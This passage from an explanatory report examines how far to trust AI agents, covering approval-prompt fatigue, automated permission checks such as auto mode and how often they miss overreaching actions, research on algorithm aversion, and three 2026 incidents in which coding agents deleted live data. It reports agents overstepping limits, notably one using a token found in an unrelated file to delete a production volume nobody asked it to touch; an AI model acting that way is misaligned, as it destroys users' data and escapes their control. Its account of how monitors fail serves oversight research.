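The testers were a poor second check on auto mode because they tended to miss the same commands it missed. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

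Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers who study security warnings call this *habituation*, meaning that people pay less attention to a message the more often they see it. But some of the drop could be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Under the checking rule, with the invented figures for deleting files without a backup, the average loss from an unchecked job is £40. A reviewer who catches 17% of harmful errors prevents £6.80 of that loss. If answering fifty trivial prompts first lowers her catch rate to 5%, she prevents only £2. The prompts would then increase the average loss from the deletion job by £4.80, in addition to taking up her time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a tiring reviewer,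 in which asking about more actions can make the outcome less safe.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make an agent more useful. The gap is large enough that bias probably doesn't explain all of it, but in some ways the experiment still makes the software look better than it is.

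The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Somebody working on her own files might have checked more carefully, especially before approving a command that would delete them. The testers' 13.6% is therefore better evidence of how people click through routine prompts than of how an owner would respond to a single request to empty her shared drive.

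A high detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless actions the check blocks, because software that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic had measured this separately for an earlier version, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff. The same version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly have been from about 9% to 30%.

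Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own permission settings. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. If users kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as they would if they set trust by task, those sessions would contain more harm even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode.

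The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on auto mode. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because someone who reviews three important actions a week is in a very different position from someone who has just answered 50 prompts. But the experiment doesn't show how well the occasional reviewer would do.

### What an automated check cannot know

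Auto mode sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent can read files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project because version control makes those edits easy to review. A separate AI model checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of them. If the model blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval.

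Anthropic examined the harmful actions that the model had let through and found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but mistakenly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Independent tests suggest that this is the main weakness of automated checks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests and found that 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits got through.

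In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the 128 tasks from that study to test the permission checks in newer versions of three products. The checks approved 13 of 24 proposed actions outside the intended limits for Claude Code, 78 of 84 for Codex and 28 of 35 for Alibaba's Qwen Code. These numbers can't be used to rank the products, because each check judged its own agent's actions. The checks also blocked between 10% and 37% of the actions within the limits, so there was no clear evidence that they could distinguish the two kinds.

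In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only her own. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke restrictions that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so no check could reliably enforce them.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that spelled out the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which part of the system. On the same recorded actions, the checks' miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and the checks wrongly blocked only 2% to 3% of permitted actions. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an action outside the limits. Using a stronger checking model brought no comparable improvement.

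These are best-case results, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's own answers, and a real user won't think of every limit in advance. But a sentence that covers only some of the limits takes little effort to write. The user with the shared drive could write "delete only files in the Archive folder that I created and that nobody has opened for five years", which gives both the agent and the check a definite rule to apply.

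This also explains why auto mode did so well against the testers and so badly here. The planted commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the check only had to detect danger. But whether a deletion goes too far depends on what the user meant, which perhaps only the user knows.

Automated checks can also miss harm that isn't visible in the command itself. The same clean-up command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the project's scripts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then has an AI model judge what changed. In tests where familiar-looking commands did hidden damage, 63% of tasks ended in harm with Claude Code's auto mode, compared with 7% when the new system replaced its check. The researchers used an OpenAI model as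 the judge in both cases, so the 63% doesn't describe auto mode exactly as Anthropic ships it.

Running a command in a copy of the system first makes many otherwise irreversible actions reversible, at least until someone accepts the result. This doesn't work for emails or payments, which take effect outside the copy.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, relies more on a closed workspace. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the workspace and ran without review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 actions that needed to go outside it. In the other seven cases, the agent found another route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Trębacz and colleagues report that the model also denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, but they warn that the model gives no guarantee. It does not review actions inside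 the workspace, so it cannot protect a user's only copy of a file if she puts it there.

### When the automated check becomes the default

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on the same three plans, starting the following week.

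The published evidence comes only from Claude Code. Anthropic says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but an app that handles letters, calendars and shared documents has fewer safeguards than coding, which has tests and version control. Anthropic needs evidence from these tasks to justify extending the default to them, just as a user does to justify carrying trust over from one task to another.

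The change also makes settings weaker evidence of how much people trust agents. When Claude Code asked for approval by default, a user who turned on auto-approve had made a choice, even if a careless one. Someone who now runs an agent in auto mode may never have considered whether to require approval. If the share of sessions without manual approval rises after August, that won't show that people trust agents more.

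A user can still switch to manual approval for one job. For the shared drive, the tester results suggest doing this in a fresh session, before dozens of routine prompts have made her less attentive. But even early in a session, the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, so she would be unwise to rely on an approval prompt instead of a backup when deleting anything.

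## Which failures cost the most trust

People lose more trust over some failures than others, although the tally of successes and failures counts every failure the same. Suppose the user's assistant addresses a letter to the wrong landlord, cites a page that doesn't support its claim, and states an out-of-date tax rate with complete confidence. How much trust she loses each time depends on whether she notices the mistake, whether she could imagine making it herself, how sure the assistant sounded, and what it had got wrong before. The amount of harm the mistake did may matter little.

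### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of its five experiments, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application details to predict how well business students had done. First, some saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students and how far off they were. Others made the 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

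The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even they chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

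Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated and its predictions were then off by an average of 23 percentiles. Confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 among people who hadn't seen its results and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. But the drop only brought it level with people's confidence in themselves, and most still bet on themselves, which was more of a mistake than losing some confidence in the model.

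Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, but their data make this less clear. In most of the experiments the human was the participant, and people may forgive themselves. When the human was a stranger, participants' confidence fell by 0.32 points after they saw the stranger's forecasts and by 0.44 points after they saw the model's.

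Later work supports this doubt. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. In two of them, one with a predictive model and one with a large language model, participants avoided the algorithm more after a blatant mistake than after one that was equally wrong but harder to spot. They avoided another person after a blatant mistake about as much as they avoided the algorithm.

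Algorithm aversion also depends on the situation. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through a series of forecasts and did not confirm the effect. Liang, Sloane and colleagues, in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told participants how accurate an algorithm was and let them assess their own skill. Participants then ignored the algorithm when the task was easy and used it when the task was hard, which is a simple form of task-specific trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. If that holds for assistants, an error should discourage the user less from having the assistant draft letters, which she can edit, than from having it take actions that she can only accept or refuse.

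### Mistakes a person would not make

A blatant mistake is easy to see, and it may also seem to reveal more about the assistant, because people often judge a model as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit *human projection* in *Human Learning about AI* (2025).

They tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the same problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, and its success on a problem had almost no relation to how hard people found that problem.

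The 911 participants who made predictions about ChatGPT gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. They then saw it succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate more than a failure on a hard one.

This effect is modest, though. The estimate fell by a further 0.8 points for every 10 points by which a failed problem was easier for people. Failing one of the easy problems, which 9% of people got wrong, therefore lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than failing one of the hard ones, which 77% got wrong. Difficulty mattered more after a success, which raised the estimate by about 13 points more on a hard problem than on an easy one. People also drew these inferences more strongly about other people than about ChatGPT, so they were only partly projecting.

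A second experiment tested whether more experience corrects the habit. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person, and saw whether each answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the researchers presented the AI as human-like and called it "Morgan", 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When they presented it as a black box, the figures were 73% and 15%.

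Only 117 people took part in that version. An earlier sample of 309, who had less information about which problems were hard, were also less likely to choose the AI for everything when it was described as a black box, but they weren't more likely to find the best policy. Still, the result is a reason for caution about assistants with names and friendly manners, because these traits may encourage users to judge the assistant as they would a colleague.

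### Two useless answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux then tested real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a set of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. One parent asked which brand of car seat to buy and got advice on where in the car to install one. Another asked the same thing in different words and got a comparison of baby food brands.

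Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily have misunderstood the question in the first way. The researchers found five such pairs, which parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 other current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones, which were either both the more reasonable answers from their pairs or both the less reasonable ones.

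Trust fell 75% further after unreasonable answers than after reasonable mistakes, and participants' estimate of the chance that Dewey would answer a random question correctly fell 80% further. At the end, participants could choose between links to the chatbot and a list of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. The difference in use is weak evidence, because it reflects only about 15 people versus 6.

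This reaction is the opposite of what a user needs when deciding what to check. Someone who wants a car seat won't buy baby food by mistake, but an answer that misunderstands her question in a believable way is more likely to mislead her. In the checking rule, the chance of catching an absurd mistake (d) is high even at a casual glance, while she can miss a plausible one even when reading carefully. If she cuts her trust after the misaddressed letter but not after the unsupported citation, she'll end up checking letters she was going to read anyway instead of citations.

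Assistant makers could make this worse. In an interview for *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (Zaino, 2025), Raux suggested that training might take account of how people interpret mistakes, because some damage trust more than others. An assistant trained that way would make fewer absurd mistakes, but if its plausible mistakes stayed as common, users would have fewer warnings that it makes mistakes at all.

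It is unclear whether projection misleads people about today's assistants. The mathematics results describe a model from 2023, and the evidence is mixed on whether tasks that are harder for people are also harder for newer models. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. For a user who knows little about how an AI works, human performance may be the best guide available.

### Confident mistakes

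An assistant can also be wrong about how likely it is to be right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). For each of 60 questions, participants saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. The AI was simulated, so the age of the model matters less here.

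Normally the simulated AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. But it gave one group wrong answers to questions 11 to 15, all with 70% to 100% confidence, before returning to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a control group without this run of errors. A third group saw five correct answers with low confidence instead, and their bets fell much less.

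The researchers also varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single mistake had no statistically clear effect on bets. Most of the drop came by the fifth mistake, and later mistakes didn't lower bets further.

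Late in the game, participants in the five-mistake row could tell when the AI was right almost as well as the control group (90% against 92%), yet they still bet 1.5 cents less. They seem to have relearned how to read the AI's confidence but remained less willing to act on it.

That caution may have been justified, because the mistakes came in a run, and a participant who suspected that the AI was prone to such runs had reason to expect another. A participant who went only by the share of right answers would have regained most of their trust by question 60. Among answers with more than 55% confidence, which were always right when the AI was behaving normally, they would have seen about five right and five wrong by question 15, and about 29 right and five wrong, or 85% right, by question 60.

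Bets are also an imperfect measure of trust. Gains and losses were equal, so anyone who thought they were more likely right than wrong could expect to earn the most by betting the full 10 cents. Lower bets may partly reflect a dislike of losing. Assistants usually express confidence in words rather than percentages, and the experiment doesn't show whether a false statement like "the rate is definitely 20%" has the same effect.

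### First, repeated and varied failures

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, asked whether it matters if a machine keeps failing in the same way. Each of their 54 participants solved six shape puzzles with a robot arm, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing. Eighteen participants saw the same failure all three times, and the other 36 saw one of each.

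Average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 after a faultless first puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures made little difference, and trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure repeatedly and those who saw different ones (p = .36). The groups differed clearly only in how intelligent they thought the robot was. Ratings were lower after two different failures than after the same failure twice, but this gap was gone by the third failure.

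Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people attribute a repeated failure to one faulty part and see varied failures as a sign of wider trouble. That would be sensible with an AI assistant too: a user has reason to trust it less with dates if it misreads them three times, but less in general if it misreads a date, invents a citation and emails the wrong person. The study is weak evidence that people reason this way, though, because only six people saw each repeated failure, and one significant result among several comparisons could be chance.

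The kind of failure mattered far more. Trust was much lower after a misplaced piece or an empty grip than after a freeze, which many participants took for thinking time. One participant objected that people rarely find themselves "picking air instead of something concrete", a reaction similar to the one to Dewey's stranger answers.

An early failure may also affect how people see what follows. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants rated their trust in a system after every five trials. The researchers concluded that early successes let people build trust and not give up when mistakes come later, whereas early mistakes can lead to distrust of the whole system. One participant who had distrusted it from the start "only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response". Someone who settles on distrust early is no longer judging the system by its total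 successes and failures, since those totals would be the same in any order.

People may also assume that a machine that has failed once will keep failing. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they believe algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), with 1,167 participants in five studies, found that people used algorithms more when the algorithms were labeled as learning. For an AI assistant, the belief that it can't learn is partly right, because correcting the assistant in one conversation doesn't retrain the underlying model, and the same mistake can return in the next. A label suggesting that the assistant learns from such corrections would raise users' trust without giving them a reason for it.

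### When distrust spreads

The betting game also tested carry-over with a version in which the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made all its confident mistakes on one type. Bets on that type dropped by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other type dropped by 0.53, more than half as much. This is a larger share than the carry-over between grammar, travel and picture questions in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, though the measures are too different for a close comparison. The carry-over makes some sense, because both types of question used the same confidence score, and someone who has found it badly wrong about mathematics has reason to doubt it about trivia.

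Distrust can also spread to other systems. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that people who saw one algorithm perform poorly became less willing to use unrelated algorithms. The researchers suggest that the bad experience weakens *human-AI collective efficacy*, roughly a person's belief that people and AI can get things done together.

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants that people generalized a failure by a government AI system more broadly than a failure by a human official. They attribute this to people seeing AI systems as a group whose members are much alike. Biswas and colleagues describe a similar result from Manoli and colleagues for moral failures. Harmful behavior by one AI made people distrust AI systems in general more than harmful behavior by one person made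 them distrust people.

Treating AI systems as alike can be reasonable when two products run on the same underlying model. If a user's coding assistant ignores an instruction, another company's email agent built on that model may well do the same. But that failure is a poor reason to stop trusting a route planner that doesn't use the model. The user needs to know whether the two systems share the part that failed, which she often can't tell from the product names.

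### Slow learning and sharp reactions

These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that people change their beliefs only about half as far as the results warrant, but there are several ways both could be true.

The simplest explanation is that the experiments measured different things. Biswas and colleagues asked people how likely the AI was to be right. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly recorded whom people chose, and Dhuliawala and colleagues recorded bets. A person could revise her estimate slowly and still stop using the assistant at once if she has an alternative that feels safer.

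Another possibility is that a striking failure is a different kind of evidence. Suppose the user thinks there is a 90% chance that her assistant is sound and a 10% chance that it is seriously flawed. A sound assistant makes ordinary mistakes on 10% of jobs and a flawed one on 20%. After one ordinary mistake, she should still think it 82% likely to be sound:

**(0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.82**

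Now suppose she believes that a sound assistant makes an absurd mistake once in 1,000 jobs and a flawed one once in 50. After one absurd mistake, the same calculation gives a 31% chance that the assistant is sound, so she hasn't overreacted, given what she believes. The result depends on the ratio between the two rates, and she has probably based that ratio on her experience of people. If flawed assistants make absurd mistakes only twice as often as sound ones, the chance should be 82% again.

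Slow learning could also prolong the damage from a sharp reaction. Suppose a striking failure lowers her estimate of the assistant's success rate from 80% to 60%, and she holds the new estimate as firmly as if she had based it on eleven results. If she updated fully after each success, she would need eleven in a row to get back to 80%. If she moved only half as far each time, she would need about 34. This would help explain why bets recovered so poorly in the betting game. However, it predicts a slow rise, and the bets of people who had seen five confident mistakes didn't rise at all.

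An experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would use a current assistant that researchers had arranged to fail equally often, and with equally serious consequences, in every group. One group would see ordinary failures, while the others would see failures that were confident or on tasks people find easy. After every result, participants would estimate the assistant's accuracy and decide whether to rely on it. If the first explanation is right, estimates would move slowly in every group and only reliance would drop sharply. If people read striking failures as a sign of a deeper flaw, their estimates would drop too, and the drop should be smaller among participants who had first learned how often good assistants make such mistakes.

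The current evidence doesn't settle this. Müller-Trede and colleagues found a strong reaction to blatant mistakes by a language model, which suggests that the reaction isn't limited to the simple forecasting formulas of 2015. But the figures for easy mathematics problems and for confident mistakes date from 2023, when many participants had used a chatbot for less than a year, if at all. People who have since seen assistants write working software but miscount the objects in a picture may now expect strange failures, or they may find them even more shocking.

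## Finding out what failed: three cases of deleted data

Suppose the software owner has her assistant clean up the shared drive, and a week later she finds that this year's accounts are missing. The assistant may have misread the dates on the files, or it may have had no way of knowing that the accounts folder was still in use. She may have given it access to more of the drive than the job needed. Perhaps it made a small mistake that did lasting harm only because the backup had expired. Each explanation calls for a different change, and an expired backup is no reason to think worse of the assistant.

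To find out what went wrong, she needs to know what she asked for, what information the assistant had, what it was allowed to do and what it did. She also needs to know what made the loss so large, how much she can recover and what she could change. Three incidents from 2026 produced almost the same headline, that an AI agent had deleted somebody's data, but the answers to these questions were very different in each.

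### DataTalks.Club: a clean-up that reached the live system

Alexey Grigorev runs a course platform for DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. By about 11 p.m., the agent had destroyed the course platform's servers, network and database. He published a detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter under the name alexeyondata.

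Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems according to a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a *state file* and treats anything missing from that file as not yet built.

Two of Grigorev's own decisions contributed to the accident. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one, so when the agent ran Terraform, it began building a second copy of the existing system. Grigorev noticed the long list of new items and stopped it, but it had already created some of the duplicates.

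He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with it, but he didn't notice. It then told him it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool and would run Terraform's "destroy" command instead, because Terraform had created the duplicates. That command removes everything listed in the state file, and the old file listed the live platform.

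The missing file caused the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the file was restored. The agent had unpacked the file itself, so it had the information it needed to work out what the command would now remove. It ran the command without doing so, which was poor judgment. Grigorev read the agent's explanation before the command ran and thought it logical, but he didn't know that the agent had swapped the files.

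He had also given up the check that would have helped most. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, but his timeline describes an auto-approve command, which skips that step. He approved the command in the sense that the agent told him what it would do and he let it do so, but he had authorized it to delete only duplicates.

The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS automatically copied it every night, but the copies disappeared with the database. Around midnight Grigorev paid for a better support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. The support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

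Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night an automated process restores one and runs a query to confirm that it works. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and he moved the state file online so that it no longer depends on one laptop. The agent may not run any Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He seems to have stopped trusting the assistant with only this kind of action, since he mentions in the same newsletter that Claude Code helped him update material for a workshop.

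The agent's early advice against sharing the setup also deserves some credit. Sharing saved at most $120 a year. If losing the platform would have cost $50,000 (an invented figure), sharing was worthwhile only if it added less than about a 1 in 400 chance per year of that loss. Claude judged this trade-off better than Grigorev did, but an hour or so later it judged the clean-up worse than a cautious engineer would have. Someone who trusts the agent less on everything after such an incident will also start ignoring its good advice.

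### PocketOS: a token that nobody gave the agent

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system used for testing. The agent found that some login credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

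About 30 hours later, the founder, Jer Crane, posted an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The deletion required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete storage.

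He says the agent had explicit safety rules from both Cursor and the project's own configuration. The rule the agent quoted afterwards mentions only commands for Git, the version control program, but anyone who understood the rule's purpose would have applied it to a database too. The agent also appears to have assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, which it could have checked before deleting anything.

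Railway's own design made the mistake much worse. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested through the API, the interface that lets software give Railway commands, took effect immediately. Railway's public response, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, acknowledges this difference.

People had made the same mistake. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, another Railway customer deleted the volume with the live data while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, according to a support request titled *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. The customer had used the same API command. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

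Crane and Railway disagree about whether tokens could be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab answers that customers could already create narrower ones, limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented this deletion. But Crane's token was for managing web addresses, and if those belonged to the live service, it would have needed access to the live environment. The project and environment tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a program can act, not which operations it can perform, so a narrower token might still have been able to delete the live volume.

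They also differ on the backups. Crane reported that Railway stored them on the same volume as the data, so they were lost too, and that his newest usable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that the API deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups appear unavailable, but that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters such as a data center failure. The apparent loss of three months of records therefore turned out to be a few days of disruption and a lot of emergency work.

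That outcome depended on how the data was lost. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had accidentally deleted data inside a database asked for the same help. Railway replied that the two situations were very different. PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway kept safeguards for that kind of event.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the deletion of backups. It said in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* that it was also separating backups from volumes. Crane's post, written during the crisis, is mostly about the changes he wanted from Cursor and Railway, including confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself. He argues that written rules are only advice to a model and that the systems it acts on have to enforce the limits.

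He is right about where the limits belong, but the broken rule still matters for deciding how far to trust the agent. An agent that searches unrelated files for a token and then uses it for something nobody requested has failed to respect limits in a way that Grigorev's agent did not.

### 48,000 files: links that led to live data

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, the developer posted the story on Reddit and later deleted it, so only journalists' accounts remain. The fullest is Antipov's (2026) *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, which is in Russian.

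The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The project's existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 *junctions*, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them to the live project and deleted it.

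The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files. By the developer's count, only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, so about 87% of the deletions were mistakes. The script also damaged the project's Git history folder, and the developer had no other up-to-date copy. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

Deleting an old mirror to rebuild it is a reasonable step, and the agent doesn't seem to have sought access it lacked. This was mainly a failure of competence, and a fairly narrow one. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent successfully completed most of the other tasks in the wider job, which was to repair software that analyzes historical stock-options data.

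A sandbox that confined the script to the mirror could have protected the live files. Claude Code has one, but Antipov notes that it works on Windows only if the user runs the agent inside WSL2, which runs Linux on a Windows computer.

Reading a list of files before the deletion might not have helped much. A program that follows a link to a folder often lists the files there under the link's location, so the live files could have appeared under the mirror's name. Even the total might have looked normal to somebody who expected a mirror to contain the whole project. In the invented figures for the shared drive, reading the list catches 90% of mistakes, but it might catch almost none of this kind.

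None of the reports describes how much the developer recovered or what changed afterwards. SC Media UK calls the file history unrecoverable. Readers on Reddit mostly criticized the developer for having no remote backup.

### Sorting the causes

All four causes contributed to each incident to some degree:

| Cause | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment by the model | Ran "destroy" after replacing the state file | Deleted a volume without a request, on a guess | Wrote a deletion script that followed links |
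| Missing information | The state file was on another computer | It did not know what the volume held | It did not know that some folders were links |
| Excess permission | It could destroy the live system | The token reached the whole account | The script could reach the live project |
| Absent or exposed backups | Automatic copies vanished with the database | Ordinary backups became unavailable too | No current copy outside the project |

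The row on missing information needs some care, because an agent may lack information it could have found with its tools, and failing to look is poor judgment. The PocketOS agent could have checked which environment used the volume, and any program on Windows can check whether a folder is a junction. Only Grigorev's agent lacked something it couldn't get for itself, and only until he handed over the file. A user can supply a missing record, but more information won't help much if the agent doesn't look at what it already has.

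She can test how much blame the model deserves by imagining a careful person in its place, with the same information and tools. Railway's instant deletion would have surprised many people, and did surprise at least one, so that part of the PocketOS incident is weak evidence against the agent. But a careful contractor asked to fix something in a test environment would not have used a token from an unrelated file to delete storage, so that part is strong evidence. Following links into live data falls in between. People who write clean-up scripts have long made this mistake, but it is reasonable to expect an agent to check for such links before deleting a folder tree.

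OpenAI gave a similar mixture of causes for a series of deletions by its own model, GPT-5.6. Willison (2026) quotes a July statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whose team had looked into "a handful of reports". He said the deletions most commonly happened when the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox or an automated check. The model then tried to redefine $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. A company has an interest in mentioning the user's settings first, but OpenAI also admitted the model's error. Users need to know about both the settings and the error to decide whether to leave full access on and whether to trust the model with temporary files.

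Sometimes it isn't even clear which model failed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an automatic safety feature had switched the developer to a different model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. A user who doesn't notice such a switch will count the failure against the wrong model.

Of the four causes, a user has the most control over permissions and backups. Tighter permissions would have prevented all three losses, even with the same models. A usable backup would have limited each loss to the hours or days needed to restore the data.

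In all three cases, the command that destroyed the data also destroyed the backup or put it out of the user's reach. Grigorev's automatic copies depended on the database, PocketOS's ordinary backups depended on the volume, and the third developer's Git history was inside the project folder.

This changes the earlier calculation for the shared drive, which allowed for a 5% chance that the backup would fail. That figure is reasonable if backups fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's mistake, such as a corrupt disk. If the mistake can also remove the backup, the chance of the backup failing given that mistake may be close to 100%. The average loss from a mistaken deletion then goes back up from about £1,050 to £20,000, and looking through the list of files prevents £36 of loss per job instead of £1.89. So besides asking whether she has a backup, she should ask whether the assistant could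 delete it with its current access.

### What each cause implies for other tasks

Once the user knows the cause, she can decide which tasks it affects:

| Cause | Coding | Research | Drafting | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
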